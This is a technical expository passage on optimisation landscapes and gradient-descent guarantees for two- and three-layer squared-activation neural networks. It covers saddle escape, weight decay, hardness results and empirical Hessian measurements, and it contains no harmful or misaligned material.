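The guarantee assumes two constants that hold for all weights. The gradient must change at a rate of at most $\ell$, which means that no curvature exceeds $\ell$ in absolute value, and the Hessian must change at a rate of at most $\rho$. For a loss $f$ with lowest value $f^*$, $p$ weights and a starting point $W_0$, and for any $\varepsilon\le\ell^2/\rho$, the procedure returns an $\varepsilon$-second-order stationary point with probability $1-q$ within

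$$O\!\left(\frac{\ell\,(f(W_0)-f^*)}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log^4\frac{p\,\ell\,\Delta}{\varepsilon^2 q}\right)$$

steps, where $\Delta$ is any upper bound on $f(W_0)-f^*$.

The main factor in the step count comes from how fast the loss falls. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the step size is $1/\ell$, the gradient threshold is $\varepsilon$, the wait after a kick is $\ell/\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon}$ steps, and the required drop in loss over that wait is $\sqrt{\varepsilon^3/\rho}$. A step taken where the gradient is above the threshold lowers the loss by at least about $\varepsilon^2/\ell$. Near a saddle, the required drop divided by the wait is also $\varepsilon^2/\ell$. The loss can fall by at most $f(W_0)-f^*$ in total, so there can be at most about $\ell(f(W_0)-f^*)/\varepsilon^2$ such steps. Plain gradient descent needs that many just to make the gradient small, so the kicks add only logarithmic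 factors.

The hard part of the proof is showing that a random perturbation rarely lands at a point from which gradient descent heads back towards the saddle. In three dimensions, these points form what Jin and colleagues call a "thin pancake" inside the ball. If two points differ only along the direction of most negative curvature, at least one of them escapes unless they are extremely close together. Every line in that direction therefore meets the pancake in a very short interval, so the pancake fills only a tiny share of the ball.

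In 2019 Jin and colleagues extended the analysis to gradients estimated from random samples of the data. If those estimates are Lipschitz in the weights, the perturbed method needs about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ steps instead of $\varepsilon^{-2}$.

### Keeping the weights bounded

The squared-activation loss has neither constant. With one unit of each sign, weights $w$ and $v$, and one example with input 1 and label $y$, the loss is $\tfrac14(w^2-v^2-y)^2$. Its second derivative in $w$ is $3w^2-v^2-y$, which has no upper limit, even when the loss is low. If $w=v=s$, the units cancel and the loss is $y^2/4$ for every $s$, while the second derivative is $2s^2-y$. A training run could therefore drift to ever larger weights without the loss rising, and no fixed step size would be safe.

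Ge and colleagues deal with this by training on a penalised loss,

$$f_\gamma(W)=f(W)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\|W\|^2,$$

where $\|W\|^2$ is the sum of all squared weights. This is ordinary weight decay. Since $f$ is never negative, $\|W\|^2\le 2f_\gamma(W)/\gamma$, so the weights stay bounded as long as the penalised loss does. Gradient steps can't raise it. A kick can, though only slightly, and the procedure continues after a kick only if the loss has since dropped below where it was before. Starting from zero weights, Ge and colleagues show by induction that the penalised loss never exceeds $f(0)+1$, which keeps $\|W\|^2$ below $\Gamma=2(f(0)+1)/\gamma$. If the inputs have length at most $B$ and the labels have size at most $Y$, the constants

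$$\ell=3B^4\Gamma+YB^2+\gamma,\qquad \rho=6B^4\sqrt{\Gamma}$$

are valid throughout that region.

The penalty's own Hessian is $\gamma$ times the identity, so it raises every eigenvalue by exactly $\gamma$. If the penalised loss has no eigenvalue below $-\gamma$, the original loss has none below $-2\gamma$, and the landscape bound gives

$$f(W)\le\frac{nd\,(2\gamma)^2}{4\sigma^2}=\frac{nd\,\gamma^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

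From here on, $\varepsilon$ is the target training loss, and the right choice of $\gamma$ is $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon/(nd)}$. The penalty also moves the stationary points, since the gradient of $f$ is generally nonzero where the gradient of $f_\gamma$ vanishes. This doesn't matter here, because the landscape bound doesn't involve the gradient.

The resulting theorem, Theorem 4 in their paper, has the same conditions on width and data as the landscape bound. Perturbed gradient descent on the penalised loss, started at zero, returns weights with $f(W)\le\varepsilon$ with probability $1-q$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of steps is at most

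$$\ell\,(f(0)+1)^2\,B^8\left(\frac{nd}{\sigma^2\varepsilon}\right)^{5/2}.$$

The formula looks like a rate of $\varepsilon^{-5/2}$, but $\ell$ also depends on $\varepsilon$. A smaller target needs a weaker penalty, which allows larger weights and hence more curvature. For small $\varepsilon$, $\ell$ is roughly $6B^4(f(0)+1)\sqrt{nd}/(\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon)$, and substituting this gives a total of about

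$$\frac{B^{12}(f(0)+1)^3\,(nd)^3}{\sigma^6\varepsilon^3}$$

up to constants and logarithms.

This bound on the number of steps is polynomial in all its parameters, but it is enormous. With 300 inputs of length one in 100 dimensions, $(nd)^3$ is $2.7\times10^{13}$, and a target loss of 0.01 multiplies that by a million. Dividing by $\sigma^6$ can only make it larger, since $\sigma$ is at most 1 for inputs of length one. Bad conditioning increases this bound much more than it did the landscape bound. When the third input in the earlier three-example data set moved to within 0.1 radian of the first, the factor in the loss bound rose about thirtyfold. The bound on the number of steps rises by the cube of that, roughly 25,000-fold.

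### What happened in the experiments

In Ge and colleagues' own runs, simple gradient descent drove the loss to zero far faster than the theorem requires. Their synthetic data set had the same sizes as above, $n=300$ and $d=100$, with random inputs scaled to length one and random labels, and the network had 300 hidden units. This was a fairly easy test, because the network had 30,000 trainable weights for 300 labels, or 100 per label, whereas the theorem covers data sets with as few as four weights per label.

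The more informative experiment used MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Ge and colleagues scaled each image to length 1 and trained a network with 3,000 hidden units to output the digit as a number from 0 to 9. Without added noise, the loss fell to about 0.1 and then decreased slowly. After they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every pixel, the loss fell geometrically to below $10^{-5}$. They attribute the slow phase to very small singular values of $X$, which the noise increases. The noise is larger than its standard deviation suggests, because over 784 pixels it forms a vector of length about 0.28, compared with 1 for the image.

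Results with random labels give some support to this explanation. The network fitted these labels badly on the raw images and very accurately on the noisy ones. The true digits correlate with prominent features of the images, so their residuals lie mostly outside the weak directions of $X$, while the residuals of random labels need not. The network trained on raw images with true labels also had a mean squared error of 1.21 on new images, against about 8 for always predicting 4.5, although the theory does not cover test error.

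Ge and colleagues used Adam for all the MNIST runs, rather than the algorithm in the theorem. They trained on batches of 128 images and multiplied the learning rate by 0.3 every 15 passes through the data, which they found crucial for high accuracy. The experiments therefore support the claim about the landscape, particularly the role of $\sigma$, more than they support the step count.

### Gradient descent without the kicks

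Most training code does not deliberately perturb the weights, and in the limit it may not need to. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) showed that if every saddle is strict, gradient descent from a random start with a small enough fixed step almost surely does not converge to a saddle. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (Panageas and Piliouras, 2016) extended this to stationary points that are not isolated and to losses without a global bound on curvature. The squared-activation loss needs both extensions because its curvature has no global bound and its stationary points usually come in continuous families, since rotating the positive units' weight vectors into one another leaves the output unchanged.

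Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, use the function $x_1^2-x_2^2$ to illustrate how long gradient descent takes to escape a saddle, which results about its limit don't cover. With a step size of ¼, each step halves $x_1$ and multiplies $x_2$ by 1.5. Gradient descent therefore converges to the saddle only if it starts exactly on the line $x_2=0$, which has zero area. From $x_2=10^{-6}$, it takes about 34 steps to reach $x_2=1$, so a single saddle causes little delay unless the start is extremely close to that line.

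Escape times can grow exponentially when a run passes many saddles in a row. While the run escapes the first saddle along $x_1$, the coordinate it needs to escape the second shrinks. At the rates in the example, an escape lasting $t$ steps shrinks the next coordinate by a factor of $2^t$, and growing back by a factor of 1.5 per step takes about $1.7t$ steps. If each escape takes 1.7 times as long as the one before, the twentieth takes over 20,000 times as long as the first.

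Du and colleagues construct a smooth function of $d$ variables with a chain of saddle points and start gradient descent at a point drawn uniformly from a cube. With probability one, gradient descent stays a constant distance from every local minimum for a number of steps exponential in $d$, and for a suitable tolerance it does not visit an approximate second-order stationary point in that time. Perturbed gradient descent spends about the same time at each saddle, because each perturbation restores the coordinates that had shrunk, and it finishes in polynomial time. The result rules out a general polynomial-time guarantee for unperturbed gradient descent. However, the function was designed for this purpose and is not the loss of any network, so the result does not show that network training meets such chains of saddles.

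Practitioners usually compute gradients on random batches, and the resulting noise often moves the weights away from a saddle point, as an added random perturbation would, but not always. In the squared-activation network, the gradient of each single example's loss with respect to $w_i$ is a multiple of $x_jx_j^\top w_i$. When all the weights are zero, this gradient is zero for every example, so there is no batch noise and stochastic gradient descent stays there, just as full-batch gradient descent does.

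### Hard in general, polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$

A hardness result appears to contradict the step counts above. In *The Computational Complexity of Finding Second-Order Stationary Points*, Kontogiannis, Pollatos and colleagues (2024) prove that finding these points is PLS-complete for bounded functions with Lipschitz gradient and Hessian. PLS (polynomial local search) is a class of search problems in which every candidate has a score and a quick rule gives a neighbour for each candidate. A solution is any candidate whose given neighbour is no better. A solution always exists, but following the rule may take exponentially many moves to reach one. Complexity theorists widely believe that PLS-complete problems, the hardest in the class, have no polynomial-time algorithm.

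The guarantee for perturbed gradient descent counts steps in terms of $1/\varepsilon$, while the hardness result measures time against the length of the input. A tolerance of $\varepsilon=2^{-k}$ takes only about $k$ binary digits to write down, so a step count proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ is proportional to $4^k$, which is exponential in $k$. Going from 10 binary digits of accuracy to 20 multiplies the number of steps by about a million. Perturbed gradient descent is efficient when a moderate tolerance is enough, and the hardness result concerns very high accuracy. The hardness doesn't require high dimension, since Kontogiannis and colleagues build their hard functions on a two-dimensional grid.

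Finding a second-order point is also no harder in this classification than finding a point with a small gradient, which Hollender and Zampetakis had already shown to be PLS-complete. When the variables are constrained to a bounded polyhedron, however, finding an approximate second-order stationary point is NP-hard.

These results are about arbitrary smooth functions, and a particular network can be much easier to fit. For the squared activation, standard linear algebra solves the underlying least-squares problem for the matrix $A$ to high accuracy. The eigenvectors of the solution, suitably scaled, give the weights. Those with positive eigenvalues go to the positive units and the rest to the negative ones. Fitting this network therefore doesn't require gradient descent, but the network is interesting because one can prove that gradient descent would work.

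### Where trained networks end up

For networks outside the theory, one can train them and look at the Hessian. Interpreting the result takes some care. Write $h_j$ for the network's output on example $j$. For the loss $L=\frac1{2n}\sum_j\delta_j^2$,

$$\nabla^2L=\frac1n\sum_{j}\nabla h_j\nabla h_j^\top+\frac1n\sum_j\delta_j\nabla^2h_j .$$

The first sum has no negative eigenvalues, so all negative curvature comes from the second, just as it came from the residual matrix $M$ for the squared activation. The second sum shrinks with the residuals as long as the outputs' second derivatives stay moderate. A network that has reached low loss will therefore tend to have a nearly positive semidefinite Hessian whether or not the approximate claim is true of it. The claim is that approximate second-order stationarity implies near-optimal loss, so the training runs that test it are the ones that got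 stuck at high loss.

Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) computed exact Hessians for small networks in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*. Most eigenvalues were close to zero, and a few were large and positive. Some were still negative long after the loss had stopped falling noticeably, though they were orders of magnitude smaller in magnitude than the large ones. When they varied the hidden layer from 10 to 70 units on 1,000 MNIST images, the share of negative eigenvalues stayed the same. They concluded that training had not yet found a local minimum and might take exponentially long to find one. An approximate second-order stationary point is a weaker requirement that allows small negative eigenvalues.

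For larger networks, researchers estimate the Hessian's extreme eigenvalues by multiplying the Hessian by chosen vectors. Each product takes about as much computation as two gradients. The curvature along any trial direction is at least $\lambda_{\min}$, so apart from rounding and sampling errors, these estimates can miss negative curvature but can't indicate it where there is none. This biases them towards the conclusion that the Hessian is nearly positive semidefinite.

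Recent measurements after ordinary training look much like the older ones. In *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type*, Gabdullin (2025) found mainly positive spectra across many datasets, optimisers and fine-tuning runs. Mainly negative spectra appeared only when something outside the optimiser manipulated the gradients. *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima* (2026) reports smallest eigenvalues close to zero for most training methods, but a long negative tail for one combination of methods designed to seek flat regions.

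Stalled runs are more informative. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) follows networks whose loss sits on a plateau before dropping suddenly. On the plateau, the largest eigenvalue was typically about 2.8 and the smallest about $-0.005$. The plateau is therefore a saddle, but a curvature test with a tolerance of 0.01 would have accepted it while most of the improvement was still to come. This is the same weak-curvature failure as in the small example $\tfrac12(xuv-1)^2$, but in an actual training run. After the drop, the smallest eigenvalue rose to about $+0.0001$, and the paper describes this point as the "first genuine local minimum" of the run. That conclusion is less certain, because the estimate came from 50 rounds of an iterative method on 512 examples, and a slightly positive estimate can hide a slightly negative eigenvalue.

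Large step sizes can also stall training. The theory above needs steps of at most about $1/\ell$, which practitioners often exceed. In *Flatland* (2026), runs with large steps sometimes jumped within about 100 iterations to regions where the largest eigenvalue was as small as it can be for that network, and then failed to train. The points there were approximately stationary, with both positive and negative eigenvalues. Successful runs came near such flat regions only later, for instance after 1,200 iterations. The failed runs therefore stalled near saddles rather than bad local minima, but whether a given tolerance would detect these saddles depends on how negative the eigenvalues are.

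Adam can stall at saddles even after careful tuning. In *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall*, Podorozhny (2026) studied networks trained to reproduce a single image, using the full data at every step so that the gradients contained no sampling noise. On the FINER architecture, Adam stalled at saddles, while methods that use curvature information reduced the mean squared error to $10^{-12}$ of the squared peak brightness or lower. Adam rescales each weight separately, so it can't correct for stiff and flat directions that mix many weights. Podorozhny tracks saddles by the share of eigenvalues that lie below minus 0.1% of the largest one. This share is a useful summary of the spectrum but a poor substitute for $\lambda_{\min}$, because a single strongly negative eigenvalue is enough to fail the second-order test but would add only 0.000005 to the share in FINER, which has around 200,000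 weights.

A small gradient can also be misleading, because there may be no stationary point nearby. Earlier studies used variants of Newton's method to search for stationary points of network losses, and reported that those with high loss always had many directions of negative curvature. *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* (Frye, Simon and colleagues, 2020) showed that such searches often end instead where the Hessian maps the gradient to almost zero. This happens at $x=\sqrt2$ for the function $\tfrac14x^4-3x^2+9x$. The slope there is about 3.3, but the curvature is zero and the slope is at a local minimum, so a method that tries to shrink the slope gets stuck, while gradient descent would continue downhill.

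Frye and colleagues ran 100 searches for stationary points on a small network that compresses and reconstructs shrunken MNIST images. Only 14% ended at likely stationary points, 28% ended in gradient-flat regions, and the rest met neither criterion. Yet the points with the flattest gradients reproduced the pattern of loss and curvature in the earlier studies, which undermines those studies as evidence about stationary points. The likely stationary points had some negative curvature and the same loss as a network with all weights at zero. In a separate over-parameterised network, they observed a bad local minimum.

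This problem affects the approximate claim less than the exact one, because the approximate claim doesn't need a true stationary point nearby. But a gradient-flat region with a small enough gradient and at most slight negative curvature would satisfy the definition whatever its loss, as points far from the origin do for the function $w^2/(1+w^2)$.

Measurements on large language models are just beginning. *HessFormer* (2025) estimated the spectrum of a DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights, but it could run only about ten iterations before numerical errors produced spurious copies of eigenvalues. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, spread the computation over many processors and reached models of about 100 billion weights. They found very large negative eigenvalues for OpenAI's 120-billion-weight open model, which taken at face value would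 mean that training had stopped far from any second-order stationary point. They call the result only indicative. It rests on ten iterations, and they evaluated the loss on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles that is not known to be the model's training data. A model can be at a nearly flat point of its training loss even if the loss on other data is steep and has negative curvature there.

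## Other networks with squared activation: one output sign, weight decay, fewer hidden units, a third layer

The two-sign bound of Ge and colleagues places no condition on the gradient. Other results for squared activation relax that bound's conditions on width, output signs or data, but most of them require a small gradient, and several cover only exact stationary points.

### One unit fewer of each sign

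Soltanolkotabi and colleagues require only $d$ positive and $d$ negative output weights, of any size. For any inputs and labels, every local minimum is then global and every saddle is strict. The weight vectors whose output weights share a sign may now be linearly independent, which rules out the cancelling move, but in that case any point with zero gradient is a global minimum.

The gradient of $f$ with respect to $w_i$ is $a_iMw_i$, so at an exact stationary point $Mw_i=0$ for every unit. If the $d$ positive units have linearly independent weight vectors, those vectors span the whole space, so $M=0$ and the network has the best quadratic fit. The same holds for the negative units. If neither group's weight vectors span the space, both groups are linearly dependent, so the cancelling moves exist for both signs and a positive semidefinite Hessian implies $M=0$ as before.

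A short calculation supplies the curvature margin that the theorem lacks, when all output weights are $\pm1$ and the inputs have length at most $B$. Let $s$ be the smallest singular value of the matrix whose columns are the $d$ positive units' weight vectors. If the gradient has length at most $\varepsilon_g$, then $\|M\|\le\varepsilon_g/s$, which is a good bound unless $s$ is small. If $s$ is small, the weight vectors nearly cancel: some unit vector $u$ gives $\|\sum_iu_iw_i\|=s$. Moving the positive units by $u_iz$ then leaves squared terms that add at most $2B^4s^2$ to the curvature. So if the Hessian has no eigenvalue below $-\varepsilon_H$, then $M$ has none below $-\varepsilon_H-2B^4s^2$. The negative units bound the positive eigenvalues in the same way. At the worst value of $s$ the two bounds meet, and

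$$\|M\|\le\varepsilon_H+(2B^4\varepsilon_g^2)^{1/3}.$$

The loss is then at most $nd\|M\|^2/(4\sigma^2)$, as before. Under the usual pairing $\varepsilon_H=\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon_g}$, the second term shrinks faster than the first, so for small tolerances, giving up the spare units barely worsens the rate. However, the point must now have a small gradient.

### One output sign

With every output weight at $+1$, the network can't fit negative labels. It can't fit every set of positive labels either, because the matrix $A=\sum_iw_iw_i^\top$ is positive semidefinite. Take the inputs $e_1$, $e_2$ and $(e_1+e_2)/\sqrt2$ from the earlier example. If the first two labels are 1, fitting them requires both diagonal entries of $A$ to be 1, so the off-diagonal entry lies between $-1$ and $1$. The output on the third input is 1 plus that entry, which is at most 2, so the network can't also fit a third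 label of 3.

The Hessian also gives less information. With at least $d+1$ positive units, the cancelling move adds $t^2zz^\top$ to $A$, which lowers the loss when $z^\top Mz$ is negative. When $z^\top Mz$ is positive, lowering the loss would require subtracting a square, which no positive unit can do. A nearly positive semidefinite Hessian therefore limits only how negative the eigenvalues of $M$ can be. For two positive units and one training example with input 1 and label 1, the loss is $\tfrac14(w_1^2+w_2^2-1)^2$. At $w_1=10$, $w_2=0$, the Hessian is positive definite, with eigenvalues 299 and 99, yet the loss is about 2,450 and the gradient has length 990.

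At an exact stationary point, $Mw_i=0$ for every unit, so $\langle M,A\rangle=0$, where the brackets mean the sum of products of matching entries. The loss is still the convex function $g(A)$ with gradient $\tfrac12M$. For any positive semidefinite matrix $B$,

$$g(B)\ge g(A)+\tfrac12\langle M,B-A\rangle=g(A)+\tfrac12\langle M,B\rangle\ge g(A).$$

The last step holds because $M$ and $B$ are both positive semidefinite. The curvature condition makes $M$ positive semidefinite, and the gradient condition removes the term $\langle M,A\rangle$. Together, the two conditions guarantee the best fit that a one-sign network of any width can achieve.

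Soltanolkotabi and colleagues prove an approximate version for labels that come from a teacher, meaning a second network of the same kind with fixed weights. The teacher's nonzero output weights are all positive (or all negative, with the student's signs matched). Let $A^*$ be the teacher's matrix and $T$ the sum of its eigenvalues, which for standard Gaussian inputs is also the average label. The student has $m>d$ units, all with output weight $\nu>0$, and the number of examples lies between a constant times $d\log d$ and a constant times $d^2$. Then, with probability at least $1-12de^{-\gamma d}-8/d$ for some constant $\gamma$, every point whose gradient has length at most $\varepsilon_g$ and whose Hessian has no eigenvalue below $-\varepsilon_H$ satisfies

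$$L\le\frac{\varepsilon_g}{\sqrt\nu}\max\!\Big(\sqrt{1+14T},\;\frac{4\varepsilon_g}{\sqrt\nu}\Big)+\frac{\varepsilon_H}{2\nu}\,T .$$

Here $L=2f$ is the loss with the factor $\tfrac1{2n}$. The proof starts from the identity $L=\tfrac12\langle A-A^*,M\rangle$, which holds because the teacher fits the labels exactly. The part with $A$ is proportional to the inner product of the weights with the gradient, so it is at most a constant times $\varepsilon_g\|W\|$. The part with $A^*$ is at most $\varepsilon_HT/(2\nu)$, because $M$ has no eigenvalue below $-\varepsilon_H/\nu$. The proof then has to bound $\|W\|$. With Gaussian inputs, weights much larger than the teacher's make the outputs far too large on average, and the loss then falls steeply as the weights shrink towards zero. A point with a small gradient therefore can't have very large weights. This step needs $n$ to be at least of order $d\log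 d$. The argument needs no upper limit on $n$, because the teacher fits any number of its own labels.

With $T=\nu=1$ and a small gradient tolerance, the bound is about $3.9\,\varepsilon_g+0.5\,\varepsilon_H$. It is linear in the tolerances, whereas the two-sign bound is quadratic in $\varepsilon$. Cutting the guaranteed loss tenfold therefore takes tolerances ten times smaller with the linear bound and about three times smaller with the quadratic one. The linear bound can still be the stronger of the two, because it contains no singular value and no factor $d$. For Gaussian inputs with $n$ at half of $d^2/2$, the two-sign bound is roughly $0.37\,d\,\varepsilon_H^2$ when written for $L$ and its Hessian. With $d=100$, this is smaller than $0.5\,\varepsilon_H$ only when $\varepsilon_H$ is below about 0.014.

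The true dependence on $\varepsilon_g$ may be better than linear, but it can't be quadratic in general. With a single weight, input 1 and label 0, the loss is $\tfrac12w^4$ and the slope is $2w^3$. Where the slope equals $\varepsilon_g$, the loss is about $0.2\,\varepsilon_g^{4/3}$ and the curvature is positive. Quadratic dependence fails when the teacher's output doesn't depend on some input direction, because the student's weights in that direction should be zero but shrink very slowly.

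### How wide the networks had to be in experiments

Soltanolkotabi and colleagues also trained such networks on 100 Gaussian inputs, with labels from random teachers whose output weights were all 1. For each combination of sizes they drew ten teachers and ran gradient descent from ten random starts per teacher, with random signs for the initial output weights. They counted a teacher as a success only if all ten runs reached a global minimum, and fitted a curve to the share of successes. The table gives the point where the fitted curve crosses one half.

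| Activation | Size held fixed | Half of the teachers succeed at | Hidden-layer weights there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | $d=10$ | $m=11.4$ | 114 |
| Softplus | $m=10$ | $d=10.7$ | 107 |
| Squared | $d=20$ | $m=5.5$ | 110 |
| Squared | $m=5$ | $d=25.4$ | 127 |

With softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, every run succeeded from $m=13$ in the first row and from $d=12$ in the second. In all four rows, the change comes soon after the number of weights exceeds the number of examples.

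The squared networks succeeded at widths far below those the theorems cover. With $d=20$, about 6 units were enough, while the two-sign theorem requires 40. However, the experiment is weaker evidence than the theorem, because ten runs can easily all succeed even when a bad local minimum exists, if few starting points lead to it, and because labels from a teacher are easier to fit than arbitrary ones.

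In another experiment, the labels were random Gaussian numbers, and softplus networks reached a global minimum once they had more than about $1.5n$ hidden-layer weights. The paper reports that the output weights in these runs were all ones, but also that wide networks reached zero training loss. These statements conflict because a sum of softplus units is always positive and about half of the labels were negative. Some output weights must have been negative, at the start or after training.

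### Weight decay and other convex losses

The theorem of Du and Lee mentioned earlier, for $m\ge d$ units with output weight $+1$ and weight decay, holds for any data and any twice-differentiable convex loss, including the logistic loss used for classification as well as the squared difference.

Weight decay fits this argument because the sum of squared weights equals the trace of $A$. The penalised loss is therefore still convex in $A$, and its gradient $G$ replaces $M$. If the weight vectors span the space, stationarity implies $G=0$. Otherwise, a spare direction exists, and the curvature condition implies that $G$ is positive semidefinite.

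The theorem covers exact stationary points only. With one more unit, $m\ge d+1$, convexity gives an approximate version in a few lines. Let $F$ be the penalised loss as a function of the weights, and let $W^*$ be weights that minimise it, with matrix $A^*$. By convexity, $F(W)-F(W^*)\le\langle G,A\rangle-\langle G,A^*\rangle$. The gradient with respect to $w_i$ is $2Gw_i$, so the first term is at most $\tfrac12\varepsilon_g\|W\|$. The cancelling move has curvature $2z^\top Gz$, so $G$ has no eigenvalue below $-\varepsilon_H/2$. Together,

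$$F(W)-F(W^*)\le\tfrac12\,\varepsilon_g\|W\|+\tfrac12\,\varepsilon_H\|W^*\|^2 .$$

This bound requires no assumptions about the inputs or labels. If the loss is never negative and the penalty is $\tfrac\lambda2\|W\|^2$, then $\|W^*\|^2\le2F(0)/\lambda$, so the second term is at most $\varepsilon_HF(0)/\lambda$. A weaker penalty therefore requires a smaller curvature tolerance for the same guarantee.

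The guarantee is about the penalised loss, whose minimum usually has some training error. For example, with one weight, input 1 and label 1, the penalised loss is $F=\tfrac12(w^2-1)^2+\tfrac\lambda2w^2$. If $\lambda<2$, the minimum is at $w^2=1-\lambda/2$, with training loss $\lambda^2/8$. If $\lambda\ge2$, the minimum is at $w=0$, where the network outputs 0 for every input.

### Fewer units than input coordinates

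When $m<d$, bad local minima can appear even when there are few examples and a slightly wider network would fit their labels. One example uses the three inputs from the plane again, all with label 1, and a single positive unit. At $w=(1,-1)$ the outputs are 1, 1 and 0, so the network fits only the first two examples. The gradient is zero and the Hessian of $f$ has eigenvalues $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac23$, so this is a strict local minimum, with loss $\tfrac1{12}$. At $w=(\sqrt{2/3},\sqrt{2/3})$ the loss is only $\tfrac1{36}$.

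Adding a second positive unit with weight zero turns the bad minimum into a strict saddle. The residual matrix there is $-\tfrac13x_3x_3^\top$, so the loss has curvature $-\tfrac13$ as the new unit's weight moves in the direction of the third input. With units at $e_1$ and $e_2$, the network computes $x_1^2+x_2^2$ and fits all three labels.

Arjevani and colleagues show that for every $m<d$, some convex loss has bad local minima, even when the output weights are trained. A network with $m$ units can produce only matrices $A$ of rank at most $m$. Averages of such matrices can have higher rank, so the set isn't convex, and a convex function restricted to it can have local minima that aren't global. Once $m\ge d$, the network can produce every symmetric matrix. A stationary point with an invertible $A$ is then a global minimum, whatever its curvature, because the weight vectors with nonzero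 output weights span the space. Any bad local minimum must therefore have a singular $A$.

The input distribution also matters. In the one-unit example, the labels agree with the function $\|x\|^2$. Training the same unit on that function with unlimited standard Gaussian inputs gives a loss that depends only on the length of $w$ and has no bad local minimum. Arjevani and colleagues describe every stationary point of squared-activation networks for Gaussian inputs and count the negative Hessian eigenvalues at each. For most other distributions, including ones with independent coordinates, they find exponentially more stationary points. Many of these may be harmless saddles, but results proved only for Gaussian inputs, like the teacher theorem above, may give too simple a picture.

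Du and Lee have a way to make do with $m<d$, provided that

$$\frac{m(m+1)}2>n .$$

They add a small random term $\sum_iw_i^\top Cw_i$ to the penalised loss, where $C$ is a random positive semidefinite matrix of Frobenius norm at most $\delta$. With probability 1, all local minima of the new loss are global and all saddles are strict. The minimum value of the new loss exceeds that of the old one by at most $\delta\|W^*\|^2$. With 300 examples in 100 dimensions, 25 hidden units are enough.

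The proof shows that at any second-order stationary point the weight vectors are linearly dependent, so a spare direction exists. At a stationary point, $G$, which now includes $C$, sends all $m$ weight vectors to zero. If they were independent, $G$ would therefore have at least $m$ zero eigenvalues. In 100 dimensions, symmetric matrices have 5,050 free entries, and requiring 25 zero eigenvalues removes 325 of them, leaving 4,725. The 300 examples can shift $G$ in at most 300 directions. So $C$ would have to lie in a set of dimension at most 5,025 inside a space of dimension 5,050, which happens with probability zero for a random matrix.

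This count comes from semidefinite programming. A semidefinite program minimises a linear function of a positive semidefinite matrix subject to linear equations. If it has $n$ equations and an optimal solution, then it has an optimal solution whose rank $r$ satisfies $r(r+1)/2\le n$. In 2003, Burer and Monteiro proposed saving memory by writing the matrix as $WW^\top$ with only a few columns in $W$, which makes the problem nonconvex. Boumal, Voroninski and Bandeira later proved that for almost all such programs, every local minimum of the factored problem is global. A squared-activation network with one output sign has the same factorisation, with hidden units as the columns of $W$ and one linear measurement $x_j^\top Ax_j$ for each example. Du and Lee couldn't apply the earlier theorem directly because it covers semidefinite programs, not general convex losses, and excludes an exceptional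 set of problems. The random matrix $C$ moves the loss out of that set.

For approximate points, $C$ has to be far enough from the exceptional set, not just outside it. Suppose the gradient is small but not zero, and the smallest singular value of the weight matrix is $s$. Then $G$ has $m$ eigenvalues of size at most about $\varepsilon_g/s$, so $C$ is close to the exceptional set but not in it. A random $C$ lands this close with small but positive probability, and a useful result has to bound that probability, which the theorem of Du and Lee doesn't do. The result of Bhojanapalli and colleagues described earlier does cover approximate points, but for semidefinite programs with the constraints turned into a penalty.

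*High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (Martin, Biroli and Bach, 2026) analyzes gradient flow from a random start, whereas a landscape theorem has to cover every stationary point, including those that training never reaches. The network has one output sign and is trained with weight decay. The inputs are Gaussian, and a teacher generates the labels, possibly with noise. As $d$ grows, $m$ is proportional to $d$ and $n$ to $d^2$. Earlier studies of training dynamics with $m<d$ covered only the population loss, which assumes unlimited data.

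They find a threshold width below $d$. Above it, gradient flow reaches the lowest penalised loss that any positive semidefinite matrix attains, so adding units would not lower the loss further. Below it, training gets stuck at a higher loss that depends on the width. A threshold below $d$ is plausible because the trace penalty favours low-rank matrices, which a network with fewer than $d$ units can represent. Du and Lee's condition also allows widths below $d$ in this setting. If $n=\alpha d^2$, it becomes roughly $m>\sqrt{2\alpha}\,d$, or $m>d/2$ when $\alpha=\tfrac18$.

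Unlike the theorems above, the threshold comes from a derivation with several steps that are not rigorous. Martin and colleagues derive their equations with methods from statistical physics. They also replace the matrices $xx^\top$ (after centring and scaling) with Gaussian random matrices of the same mean and covariance. Simulations, mostly with $d=100$, agree with the predictions. As further support, they add random noise to the gradient flow and find that the flow's long-run distribution concentrates on global minimisers as the noise goes to zero.

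### A third layer

Two layers with squared activation can fit arbitrary labels on at most $d(d+1)/2$ examples. Ge and colleagues remove this limit by putting another layer in front. The new layer has $k$ random weight vectors $r_i$, which training never changes, and computes the features

$$z_i=(r_i^\top x)^p .$$

The squared-activation network, with output weights of both signs, then takes $z$ as its input instead of $x$. Its output is a polynomial of degree $2p$ in the original coordinates. In 100 dimensions, a quadratic form has 5,050 coefficients, while a degree-4 form ($p=2$) has 4,421,275.

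Only the middle layer's weights are trained, so the two-layer theorem applies with $k$ in place of $d$. It requires $2k+2$ hidden units and feature vectors with linearly independent tensor squares. Each tensor square contains the $k(k+1)/2$ pairwise products of the features, so independence requires at least roughly $\sqrt{2n}$ features. The three-layer theorem uses $k=2\lceil\sqrt n\rceil$. For 10,000 examples, that means 200 features, 402 hidden units and 80,400 trained weights, about eight per example.

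The tensor squares could still be dependent for unlucky inputs, so the theorem allows arbitrary inputs but adds independent Gaussian noise of variance $v$ to every coordinate. If every column of the tensor-square matrix is at least a distance $\ell$ from the span of the others, the smallest singular value is at least $\ell/\sqrt n$, so the proof bounds these distances from below. With the other inputs held fixed, the squared distance for one input is at least a polynomial in that input's noise. Carbery and Wright had shown that a polynomial of Gaussian variables is rarely very close to any given value, provided its variance isn't tiny, so each distance is probably not too small. A similar argument shows that the random features keep enough of the polynomials of degree $2p$ apart.

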